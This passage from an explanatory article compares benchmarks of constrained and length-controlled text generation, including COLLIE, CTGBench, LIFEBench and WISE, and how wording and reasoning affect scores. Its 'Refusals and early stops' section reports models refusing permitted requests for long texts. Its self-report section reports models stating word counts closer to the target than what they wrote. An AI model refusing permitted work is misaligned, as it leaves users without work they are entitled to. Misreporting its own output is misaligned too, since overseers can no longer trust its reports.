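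| word02 | A 10-letter word with "s" first, "r" third and "e" ninth | Very hard for all |
| word03 | A word of at most 10 letters that ends in "r" | Partial |
| sent01 | A sentence of exactly 82 characters | Very hard for all |
| sent02 | A 10-word sentence with given words in places 3, 7 and 10 | Very hard for all |
| sent03 | A sentence of at least 20 words, all of them short | – |
| sent04 | A sentence that includes "soft", "beach" and "math" | Easy for most models |
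| para01 | A paragraph in which every sentence begins with "soft" | Easy for most models |
| para02 | At least 4 sentences without "the", "and" or "of" | – |
| para03 | Exactly 4 sentences, each of 10 to 15 words | Very hard for all |
| para04 | At least 3 sentences, each of at least 15 words | Partial |
| para05 | Two sentences that end in "math" and "rock" | Partial |
| pass01 | Two paragraphs that end in "I sit." and "I cry." | Partial |

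The formulas leave out requirements that a human reader would take for granted. "Structured" satisfies the example for word02, but so does "sxrxxxxxex", because the formula does not require a real word. The formula and the instruction can also differ. The paper's example instruction for sent03 limits words to "less than six characters", but the formula allows six, so a six-letter word would break the instruction and still pass.

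### The 2023 results

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B, none of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4 did best, with an average compliance rate of 50.9%, more than twice the rate of any non-OpenAI model. Adding a solved example to the prompt made little difference to the two OpenAI models, so they probably understood the instructions. Results for a given structure were similar across the three sources of text, which suggests that the kind of constraint mattered more than the particular words and numbers.

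The effect of position matches the theory. GPT-4 passed 100% of the time when a sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when it had to end with one. All the models did badly when the required word or letter had to appear somewhere in the middle.

The contrast between first and last words is COLLIE's best evidence about planning. Both tasks concern whole words, so spelling matters little, and neither requires a long count. But the sentences in para05 have no maximum length, so a model can keep writing until "math" fits, as in "The subject I liked best at school was math." The task in pass01 needs even less foresight. A model could write any paragraph and add "I sit." at the end, since the checker does not test whether the passage makes sense. GPT-4 still failed this task at least 30% of the time. So some of these failures may occur because the model ends a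 sentence or paragraph at a natural place without having met the requirement.

The middle positions are less informative because they require counting as well as planning, and the ten-letter word in word02 adds spelling.

Yao and colleagues also found that exact counts were harder than ranges and much harder than one-sided limits. Part of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose a model aiming for 82 characters produces lengths spread evenly over the 21 values from 72 to 92. It would hit exactly 82 about 5% of the time and meet a minimum of 72 every time, though its ability to count is the same in both cases. A constraint is also more likely to fail when it applies to several sentences. If each sentence has a 60% chance of falling between 10 and 15 words, four sentences will all do so only 13% of the time.

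Another weakness of the comparison between exact counts and ranges is that the two tasks use different units. The exact task, sent01, counts characters, and the range task, para03, counts words. Characters are harder to count for a model that reads tokens, so the extra difficulty of sent01 could come from the unit, the exactness or both. It is fairer to compare the range in para03 with the minimum in para04, which GPT-4 met more often, because both count words within sentences. But para03 also fixes the number of sentences, while para04 only sets a minimum number.

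### More samples and feedback

The researchers also measured how often at least one of several answers passed. They collected 20 answers to each prompt from GPT-4. For a prompt that the model passes with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

GPT-4's pass rate rose from 50.9% with one attempt to just above 63% with 20. If every prompt had had a 50.9% chance of passing, 20 attempts would almost always have included a success. GPT-4's successes were therefore concentrated on some prompts, and it failed more than a third of all prompts 20 times in a row. A model that passes a prompt 14% of the time has only a 5% chance of failing it 20 times in a row, so GPT-4's chance of passing most of these prompts was probably below 14%. Rejection sampling would have been slow or useless for them.

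In another experiment, GPT-4 received automated feedback on which condition it had broken. For example, if a word had to contain exactly two v's and three i's, the feedback might be that the answer contained three v's and four i's. GPT-4 then tried again, for up to three rounds of feedback. The compliance rate rose at first but levelled off at 66%. For words with a given last letter, the rate rose from 62.1% (the paper prints the new rate as 10%, evidently a misprint), but the tasks word02, sent01 and sent02 remained hard.

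Yao and colleagues describe 66% as comparable to five independent attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of just above 63% for 20 attempts, since extra attempts cannot lower the rate. If the comparison with five attempts is right, a description of the error helped GPT-4 little more than simply trying again. For the 82-character sentence, feedback that gives the current total removes the need to recount the whole sentence, so the model only has to lengthen or shorten it by the right amount. GPT-4 apparently could not do even that reliably.

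### Reasoning models on COLLIE

Scores rose sharply once developers tested reasoning models. OpenAI's August 2025 announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, lists COLLIE results for eight models. Its announcement from a few months earlier, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, adds five more. All the reasoning models ran with high reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model write more before it answers.

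| Model | Type | COLLIE score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Direct answer | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Direct answer | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Direct answer | 54.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | Direct answer | 72.3% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 95.3% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Reasoning | 96.9% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Reasoning | 98.5% |
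| o3-mini | Reasoning | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 99.0% |

The weakest reasoning model scored 23 points higher than the best model that answers directly. Model size is unlikely to explain this gap, because GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored far above GPT-4.5, which OpenAI describes as a large, compute-intensive model.

General progress between 2023 and 2025 does not explain the gap well either. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about the same as GPT-4 had in 2023. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, compares seven models from that year without reasoning. Their COLLIE scores ranged from 43.8% to 57.1%, so a model that answered directly in 2025 did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 had two years before.

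These results suggest that reasoning helps a great deal, but a controlled test would run one model on the same prompts with reasoning on and off. OpenAI's table compares models that also differ in their training. Reasoning models typically get a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a checker like COLLIE's could easily provide the rewards. Developers also train models on similar tasks directly. Meituan's researchers found that models could not reliably produce correct example answers for some hard kinds of constraint, so they started from answers that were certain to meet a constraint and generated prompts to match, much as COLLIE takes its values from finished text. Such training could also improve answers given without reasoning. Some models may also have seen COLLIE's prompts in training, since these have been public since 2023.

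Test procedure can also affect scores substantially. GPT-4.1 scored 65.8% in OpenAI's test and 50.0% in Meituan's. Meituan's researchers used a mixture of rules and models to find the answer within each response, while OpenAI gives no details of its prompts or scoring. A difference of a few points between scores from two developers therefore means little. The 30-point gap between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini is more informative because both scores come from OpenAI.

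Even if reasoning caused the whole improvement, the scores would not show which difficulty it removed. Reasoning can help with counting, spelling and planning at the same time, and an average over 13 structures does not separate these effects.

GPT-5's score of 99.0% shows that none of the three suspected causes makes tasks of this size impossible. If the 13 structures had equal shares of the test, GPT-5 would have passed at least 87% of the tasks in each, even if all its failures were in one structure. It must therefore have written most of the sentences with an exact number of characters correctly, although it also reads tokens and writes from left to right.

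Most of the leading models now score so high on COLLIE that it barely separates them. In 2026, ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of TikTok's parent company, listed scores for nine models. Seven scored between 91.2% and 97.4%, and the other two scored 77.3% and 79.8%.

A high score on COLLIE does not guarantee success with longer texts, since o4-mini missed the exact length more than half the time in Xie and Lee's tests. GPT-4.1 nano also did far better than GPT-4.1 in those tests, even though it has the lowest score in OpenAI's table.

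### CTGBench's rules and results

Weng and colleagues built CTGBench as a course project at Stanford University to test whether models can plan ahead for constraints on the finished text. They wrote 348 prompt templates and filled in different topics, numbers and letters to make 7,740 prompts. The comparison between models uses 1,837 of these prompts, from 97 templates. Each prompt is local, global or hybrid (one rule of each kind).

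Programs check the answers to 97.1% of the prompts in the comparison. The remaining prompts depend on grammar or meaning, so another language model, Qwen3-235B, judges those answers. It also rates each answer's coherence and relevance from 1 to 3, but this rating does not affect whether the answer passes.

The table gives the percentage of prompts each model passed. The last column, which is not from the paper, is the product of each model's local and global rates. This is the hybrid rate expected if the two kinds of failure were independent.

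| Model | Local (160 prompts) | Global (675 prompts) | Hybrid (1,002 prompts) | Overall | Local × global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 | 11.1 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3 | 22.8 | 13.1 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2 | 15.0 | 13.1 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6 | 24.6 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2 | 45.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 34.4 |

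The overall score depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Hybrid prompts make up 55% of the test and local prompts only 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 37.0% overall, but it would score 48.8% if the three prompt types counted equally.

A model that has to meet two rules has two chances to fail, so we should expect lower scores on hybrid prompts, which Weng and colleagues emphasize are especially hard, than on either kind of rule alone. For Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the local and global success rates predicts the hybrid rate to within a point. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B did better than this prediction, and only Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly worse. The calculation is rough because the hybrid prompts use different rules from the other prompts, but it gives no consistent sign that combining rules adds difficulty beyond that of the separate rules.

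All five models did worse on global than on local prompts. Weng and colleagues attribute this to "planning myopia", in which a model chooses plausible next tokens without preparing for what must come later. The results fit this explanation, but many global prompts also require counting, such as one for a movie review of exactly 20 words with exactly four e's. A model could plan its sentences well and still fail because it miscounted the words or could not determine how many e's its tokens contained.

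Claude Opus 4.6 also missed nearly a quarter of the local prompts, although a program could enforce their rules without knowing how the text ends. One local prompt asks for a description of a forest without the letter "e". A model answered that a forest is "a vast natural world full of tall trees and dense undergrowth". The paper attributes the failure to "trees" and "dense", but "forest" and "undergrowth" also contain the letter. The model didn't need to count or plan a distant ending to follow this rule. It may not have known which letters the words contain, or the usual words for describing forests may have been too probable.

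Some prompts are hard for reasons that have little to do with language models. One asks for a book review that contains exactly 15 a's and in which every word has a double letter, as in "book" or "apple". That rules out "a", "the", "is" and "and". Another asks for a five-sentence paragraph about classical music with exactly 80 words that all start with "S", which would take most people a long time to write. Weng and colleagues checked the prompts and removed or revised those that seemed impossible or nearly impossible, such as a long passage made only of five-syllable words. But unlike COLLIE, they did not start from existing text, so some prompts may have no natural solution. They also give no human scores for comparison.

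The limit of 512 output tokens per response makes these puzzles harder. It includes any preparation before the tags that mark the final answer. A numbered draft of an 80-word paragraph and a clean copy would use most of the limit, so a model whose first draft failed would have little room for a second. A reasoning model with high effort can try many drafts.

### Fluent failures

Most failed answers on CTGBench still read well. Their coherence ratings averaged 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.90 for answers that passed, so fluency is a poor guide to whether an answer meets its constraint.

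Weng and colleagues add that many outputs fail by a small margin. Their main example is a sentence Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for a prompt that required every word to end in "-ly": "Yearly supply naturally flows slowly, steadily, orderly, downwardly." Only "flows" breaks the rule. However, the paper's appendix lists the same sentence as an answer to a request for a 100-word story in one-syllable words, so it is unclear which prompt produced it.

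In a much larger failure, a model asked for a movie review of exactly 20 words with exactly three e's wrote "A thrilling film, full of twists. It's a grand story, told with skill," which has 13 words and no "e". A counting error might explain an answer of 19 or 21 words, but stopping seven words early looks more like the model ended the review where it sounded complete. The coherence ratings do not show how common each kind of failure is, because they do not measure how far an answer was from its target.

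### What fine-tuning changed

Weng and colleagues also tried to improve the two Llama models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They had the models answer each training prompt several times and trained them only on the answers that passed. Selecting answers this way is rejection sampling, so the training pushes a model towards the gold model described by Kim and colleagues. Weng and colleagues used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

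| Model | Local | Global | Hybrid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 → 61.3 | 11.1 → 14.4 | 6.2 → 9.1 | 11.1 → 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3 → 67.5 | 22.8 → 21.5 | 13.1 → 12.5 | 20.8 → 20.6 |

The smaller model improved by 19.4 points on local prompts and by about 3 points on the other types. The larger model improved by 6.2 points on local prompts and got slightly worse on the rest. Weng and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches surface patterns, such as how each word should begin, but not planning.

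The clearest result is that the smaller model passed 31 more of the 160 local prompts after training. It learned from its own successful answers, so it could already produce words that met many of these rules, and training made it do so more often. The larger model's changes are too small to support strong conclusions. It passed about 10 more local prompts, but about 9 fewer of the 675 global prompts and about 6 fewer of the 1,002 hybrid prompts. Many prompts also share a template, so the results provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts would.

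Besides planning, a shortage of correct examples could explain the weak effect on global and hybrid prompts. A prompt that a model never passes adds no examples to its training data. Before the training, Llama-3.1-8B passed only 11.1% of global prompts and 6.2% of hybrid ones in the comparison. If its rates on the training prompts were similar, it had far fewer correct answers per attempt to learn from, and these probably came from the easier prompts. A fairer test would give the model equal numbers of correct examples for each type.

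### Why one model scores 99% and another 37%

The two scores come from different models under different conditions. GPT-5 could write long hidden reasoning before answering the COLLIE prompts, while Claude Opus 4.6 was limited to 512 tokens in total on CTGBench. The gap between the benchmarks is much smaller among models that answer directly. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% or 65.8% on COLLIE, depending on who ran the test, compared with 37.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on CTGBench.

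The tasks also differ. COLLIE includes several structures that most models could already handle in 2023, such as including three given words. More than half of the CTGBench prompts combine two rules, often ones that no ordinary text would follow. A model of the same ability would therefore probably score lower on CTGBench than on COLLIE.

The published results do not show how much of the gap comes from reasoning and how much from the tasks. Testing GPT-5 on CTGBench with high reasoning effort would help separate the two, as would testing Claude Opus 4.6 on COLLIE with a limit of 512 tokens. Weng and colleagues propose a related experiment in which a model would learn to keep running counts and lists of required letters in a scratchpad before writing its answer.

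## Benchmarks of length, and how wording changes the score

COLLIE and CTGBench mostly ask for a sentence or a short paragraph. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asks for texts of 16 to 8,192 words and gives partial credit for near misses, so its scores are not compliance rates. Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Zhan and colleagues asked for answers of 5 to 12 words, and compliance fell from 49.5% to 28.9% when they replaced "Answer using exactly N words" with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

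### How LIFEBench scores a text

LIFEBench has 360 base tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. They consist of 120 open questions, 120 creative tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarize. Each task appears with ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192, measured in words for English and characters for Chinese. Each length is used with three instructions, "equal to", "at most" and "at least", which makes 10,800 prompts in total.

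The scoring starts from the length deviation, which is the relative difference between the text and the target:

deviation = (output length − target length) / target length

For an "equal to" instruction, the length score is then

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation), if the text is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation), otherwise

The larger factor makes the score fall faster for texts that are too short. Zhang and colleagues chose it because a user can delete extra words more easily than write missing ones. Under "at most" instructions, only texts that are too long lose points, and under "at least" instructions, only those that are too short do. The table shows the scores for a target of 1,000 words.

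| Words written | Deviation | "Equal to" | "At most" | "At least" | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −50% | 8.2 | 100 | 8.2 | No |
| 900 | −10% | 60.7 | 100 | 60.7 | No |
| 999 | −0.1% | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 | No |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 1,100 | +10% | 81.9 | 81.9 | 100 | No |
| 1,500 | +50% | 36.8 | 36.8 | 100 | No |

Zhang and colleagues report a score of 22.3 for a text that is 50% too long, but that score would require a factor of 3 in their formula, which has a factor of 2.

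The length score measures how close a text comes to the requested length. A model asked for 1,000 words that wrote 999 every time would score 99.5, with a compliance rate of zero. If it instead wrote exactly 1,000 words half the time and refused the other half, it would score about 50, with a compliance rate of 50%. An average score of 60 could come from texts that are all 10% too short, texts that are all 26% too long, or a mixture of perfect answers and complete failures. Closeness is the more useful measure for a user who wants an essay of roughly 1,000 words, but the wrong one for a form field that accepts no more than 1,000.

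### Results by length

Of the 26 models in the study, 23 scored below 60 on "equal to" instructions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini led with 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). One-sided limits were easier, with 19 models scoring above 90 on "at most" instructions and six on "at least" instructions.

These averages weight all ten lengths equally and hide large differences in score between lengths. The table shows "equal to" scores for some of the models.

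| Model | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average of all ten lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 57.4 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 49.6 | 26.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
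| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |

Only o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 at 4,096 words, and no model reached 40 at 8,192 words. GPT-4o would average 67 if the benchmark stopped at 1,024 words, so a model's overall score depends heavily on which lengths the test includes.

GPT-4o seems to miss long targets because it usually writes at most about 1,000 words, whatever the prompt asks for, and not because it miscounts. Its average deviations on the English tasks imply that it wrote about 950 words when the target was 1,024, about 1,100 when it was 2,048, and about 1,000 when it was 4,096 or 8,192. If it were losing count, its lengths would vary widely, but their average should still rise with the target. Its technical limit of 16,384 tokens allows much longer answers.

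Some other models could not have reached the longest target, 8,192 words, in a single English response. Zhang and colleagues chose this target to match the smallest output limit among the models, but that limit is 8,192 tokens, and English text usually has more tokens than words. Nine of the 26 models have this limit, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models.

The "at most" scores are also easy to misread at these lengths. GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 on "at most 8,192 words" because its answers of about 1,000 words were well under the limit, but it scored 1.9 on "at least 8,192 words".

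### Refusals and early stops

Some models refused to write long texts. Zhang and colleagues searched the outputs for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". They counted an output with such a phrase as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words, and as a refusal with an attempt if it was longer. The longer outputs typically contain a statement that the model cannot write so much, followed by an outline or an opening chapter. Both kinds of refusal were negligible at requested lengths up to 1,024 words. At 8,192 words, refusals averaged over 10% across all models and approached 50% for o3-mini and o1-mini. The phrase search probably inflates these figures somewhat, because a character in a long story can say "I'm sorry".

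Refusals explain much of o3-mini's fall from 66.9 to 16.7. When the instruction was "at least 8,192 words" instead of "equal to 8,192 words", it scored 76.2 and fell short by 12% on average. So the model could write texts of nearly this length, but it often refused when asked for the exact number. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of safety training, which teaches models to refuse some requests.

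Safety training probably does not fully explain short answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested four base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Given a few examples in the prompt and a target of 8,192 words, these models wrote between 567 and 1,090 words on average, and some of their outputs also contained refusals. The researchers suggest that the data used to train base models contains too few long texts.

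Planning the content in advance greatly improved the scores. The researchers wrote outlines similar to a book's table of contents, had the models refine them, and then asked for creative texts of 8,192 words. DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.4 and GPT-4o mini 71.9, compared with 6.1 and 1.7 in the main test. The scores are not directly comparable, because the main test also includes summaries, questions and reasoning problems, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a difference of 70 points. Two of the four models in this experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came within 9% of the target on average despite their limit of 8,192 tokens, so at least their English texts probably took more than one response. An outline divides a very long text into sections of ordinary length, which would avoid a tendency to stop after 1,000 words without improving the model's counting.

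### The same models with and without reasoning

Reasoning models scored far higher than other models on COLLIE. LIFEBench allows a closer comparison because it includes three models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off, and three other pairs of closely related models.

| Direct answer | With reasoning | "Equal to" score | Average size of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same model, thinking on | 55.4 → 61.3 | 30% → 33% |
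| Qwen3-235B | Same model, thinking on | 52.1 → 57.7 | 22% → 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, thinking on | 57.6 → 57.8 | 19% → 23% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 48.7 → 50.6 | 23% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.4 → 44.0 | 36% → 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.3 → 47.7 | 27% → 36% |

The score rose by at most six points and fell in two of the six pairs, while the average deviation grew in all six. Both can rise together because the score cannot fall below zero, while a single text ten times the requested length adds 900 percentage points to the sum of deviations.

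In Xie and Lee's tests, Qwen3-32B hit the exact length more often with reasoning on, while its length score here hardly changed. The two results are compatible because near misses already earn 95 points or more here, so a few more exact answers barely raise the score.

To see how reasoning affects length, Zhang and colleagues read what Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before its answers to three prompts. For a 16-word story, the model drafted several sentences, numbered every word of each draft, found some one word short, and settled on a sentence of exactly 16 words. This took 466 words of reasoning.

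Asked for a 1,024-word story, Claude wrote 5,910 words of reasoning and said its draft had exactly 1,024 words, but its answer had 1,088. It had stopped numbering individual words and wrote a total after each sentence, and several of these totals were wrong. It counted 10 words in "It looked like the perfect day for the beach," which has nine, and 19 in a passage of dialogue that has 23. For an 8,192-word story, it assigned a rough word count to each part, estimated the total at 8,200 and wrote 8,961.

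Three examples from one model do not show how common this is, but they suggest why reasoning helps less as texts get longer. Numbering each word is reliable but slow, because the model has to rewrite every draft with a number before each word. Estimating a sentence's length in one step is faster, but it requires the parallel counting that is harder for transformers. The longer answers came close enough to score 88 and 83, although both would fail an exact test.

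Scores depend on more than length. At 16 words, o3-mini scored 96.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on scored 58.0. Both could easily have numbered the words of a draft while reasoning, but a model with room to reason does not necessarily use it to count.

### Can models report their own word counts?

Zhang and colleagues attribute many failures to poor awareness of length. To test this, they asked models to end each text with its actual word count and told them not to give the target instead. The targets ranged from 128 to 8,192 words.

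Most models wrote too much for short targets and too little for long ones, and the word counts they reported were closer to the target than the actual counts were. GLM-4-9B, a small open model, reported the requested number even when its text was much longer or shorter. Models that reported their lengths more accurately, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also tended to have higher length scores.

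This is weaker evidence about counting than it may seem, because the prompt contains the requested number. A model that has learned to produce consistent text may repeat that number, whatever count its internal activations contain. A false report therefore does not prove that the model lacked a usable count while writing. Accurate reports and high scores could also be linked because stronger models do better at both tasks.

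A second experiment measured counting during writing by having the models insert a marker after every 100 words in texts of 512 to 8,192 words. For short and medium targets, most models placed the markers close to 100 words apart. With longer targets the intervals varied more, and for Qwen2.5-7B they ranged from 50 to 800 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on placed the markers accurately at all lengths.

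Many models can therefore roughly track 100 words at a time but still fail to reach 4,096 words. The marker task is easier in one respect, because the model can start a new count at each marker. Even so, the results show that poor counting cannot fully explain texts that end thousands of words early.

### Newer models

Results for 2026 models come from a variant of LIFEBench. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the benchmark's tasks and formulas but set the length targets in tokens, from 32 to 1,024. The table gives the "equal to" scores.

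| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.5 | 53.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3. These figures are lower than those of many older models on the original benchmark, but they do not show that length control has got worse. People rarely ask for a number of tokens, and a model cannot easily determine how its tokenizer divides a text.

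The models in the table erred mainly by writing too much. They scored 98.9 or higher on "at least" instructions but only 51.5 to 72.7 on "at most" instructions. Confusing tokens with words would explain only part of the excess. An English word has about 1.3 tokens on average, so a model that wrote one word per requested token would overshoot by about 30%, while the models' average deviations ranged from 66% to 135%.

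Reasoning added between 10 and 18 points, more than in any pair from 2025. The newer models may use their reasoning better, or reasoning may help more with an unfamiliar unit. Leaving out very long targets could also have contributed. Running the original LIFEBench on the same models would help separate these explanations.

### IFEval and IFBench

Developers more often report a broader test called IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It contains about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check. Some concern length, such as a minimum number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require a keyword, set how often it must appear, or forbid certain words. The rest cover matters such as capital letters, punctuation and output format.

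IFEval scores responses in two ways. Strict scoring applies the checker to the unchanged response. Loose scoring also tries versions without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, and the response passes if any version does. This keeps a good answer from failing because the model opened with "Sure, here it is:". It can also let a response pass when it is slightly over a word limit, since removing a line lowers the word count. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

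OpenAI's 2025 announcement of GPT-4.1 gave IFEval scores of 87.4% for that model and 81.0% for GPT-4o. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model can hit an exact length. Most of IFEval's length instructions set only a minimum or a maximum, which LIFEBench found much easier to meet than an exact length. Zhang and colleagues note that none of the lengths exceeds 2,000 words. The score also averages length with many unrelated skills.

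IFBench, from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can follow kinds of instructions they were not trained on. It adds 58 new constraints, including some on counts and keywords. Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints and did much worse on new ones. A high IFEval score may therefore partly reflect training on similar prompts.

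### One demand in ten wordings

These benchmarks usually express a given constraint in one fixed way. Zhan and colleagues built WISE to test how much the wording matters. It has 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models each answered every task three times per wording, while the task, target and checker stayed the same.

The table combines two rounds of the experiment and averages over eleven models. Both rounds included the plainest wording, with almost the same results, 49.5% and 49.2%.

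| Wording | Round | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 1 | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 1 | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 1 | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 1 | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 1 | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 2 | 36.9% |
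| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 2 | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 1 | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 2 | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N. | 2 | 18.7% |

The averages leave out two Gemini models, whose responses averaged about three words whatever the target length. The researchers had not kept the raw responses, so they could not rule out that their software had lost part of the text.

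Negative wording does not explain the pattern, since the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain instruction. Zhan and colleagues also tried two longer positive wordings on nine of the models. On these models, the plain instruction scored 54.9%, and "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" scored 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, slightly better than the "avoid any number other than N" version at 33.8%.

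The phrase "exactly N words" may matter more than whether the sentence is positive. The three best wordings in the table all contain it, and the other seven do not. The three worst wordings and the positive wording that reached 36.7% all put the number at the end, separated from "words". Training data probably includes many examples in which the text complies with "exactly N words". The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the wordings also differ in length, grammar and naturalness.

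People had little trouble understanding these instructions. Five annotators judged whether the plain instruction and five of the less successful wordings demanded exactly N words. For each instruction, they agreed that it did in at least 90% of cases. They were unanimous about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models' compliance was 12 points lower than with the plain instruction.

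These differences suggest that planning and counting are not the only obstacles, since an eight-word answer requires the same planning and counting however the prompt is worded. In some failures, the model seems to have ignored the length requirement. When asked for gold's chemical symbol in exactly five words, GPT-5.5 answered "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." When told to "use no word count except" five, it answered "Au". Across the eleven models, answers of zero to two words made up 9.3% of outputs with this wording and 0.5% with the plain wording.

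With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scored 62.7% on the plain wording but 43.0% when the instruction was worded as "avoid any number other than N". Reasoning first might remove most of this effect, because the model could restate an awkward instruction as "I need exactly five words", but WISE does not test this.

### Changes in the ranking of models

Wording affects some models more than others, so it can change which model scores highest. In the second round, Claude Opus 4.8 led with the plain instruction, at 80.7%. With "Use no word count except N", it dropped to 24.0% and fifth place, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 41.7%. Of the 54 pairs of models that were not tied under either wording, 13 changed order.

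Some of these changes could be chance. Five models scored between 52.7% and 57.3% with the plain wording, and each score is based on 300 answers, so gaps of two or three points within this group mean little. The largest changes are well beyond such noise, and no single wording is the hardest for all models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 53.7% to 4.0% with "avoid any number other than N", while Opus 4.8 stayed near 80%. But Opus fell from 80.7% to 35.7% with the positive wording that puts the number last.

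The same prompt can score differently from one test to another. With the same plain instruction, DeepSeek Chat scored 36.3% and 34.0% in the two main rounds, and 49.3% in the test of longer positive wordings. The researchers requested the model by a general name that does not identify a fixed version, so the company may have changed the model between tests.

LIFEBench uses the instruction "Your answer must be equal to N words long", a wording that WISE did not test. Another wording might raise or lower LIFEBench's scores, but the size of the effect at 1,000 words is unknown because WISE tested only lengths up to 12 words.

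### Keywords, ranges and formats

Wording also mattered when a given keyword had to appear exactly once. For six models, compliance was 77.4% with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with an instruction to avoid anything else. Most of the additional failures left the keyword out, and in a slightly larger group that includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of such answers rose from 22.8% to 58.9%. The models may have applied "avoid" to the keyword itself. Compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3% for GPT-4o mini but rose slightly, from 88.0% to 91.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a word once takes little counting, so this is further evidence that models can fail a simple constraint by misreading it.

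A wider target reduced the effect. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the same six models complied 89.4% of the time with the positive wording and 80.6% with the avoidance wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always stayed within this range with the positive wording, although it met an exact target only 58.3% of the time. Errors in short answers thus tend to be only a word or two. With the plain exact instruction, the average error across the eleven models was 0.71 words.

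The order was reversed in a test of output format, where the avoidance wording scored highest (20.6%) and the positive wording lowest (13.1%). The models had to return only valid JSON, a standard notation for structured data, with a specified set of fields. Two Claude models scored zero with every wording. Nearly all the failures were outputs that the checker could not read as JSON, which a single introductory sentence is enough to cause. A low score may therefore reflect how a model usually presents its answers more than an inability to write JSON.

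### What counts as a word

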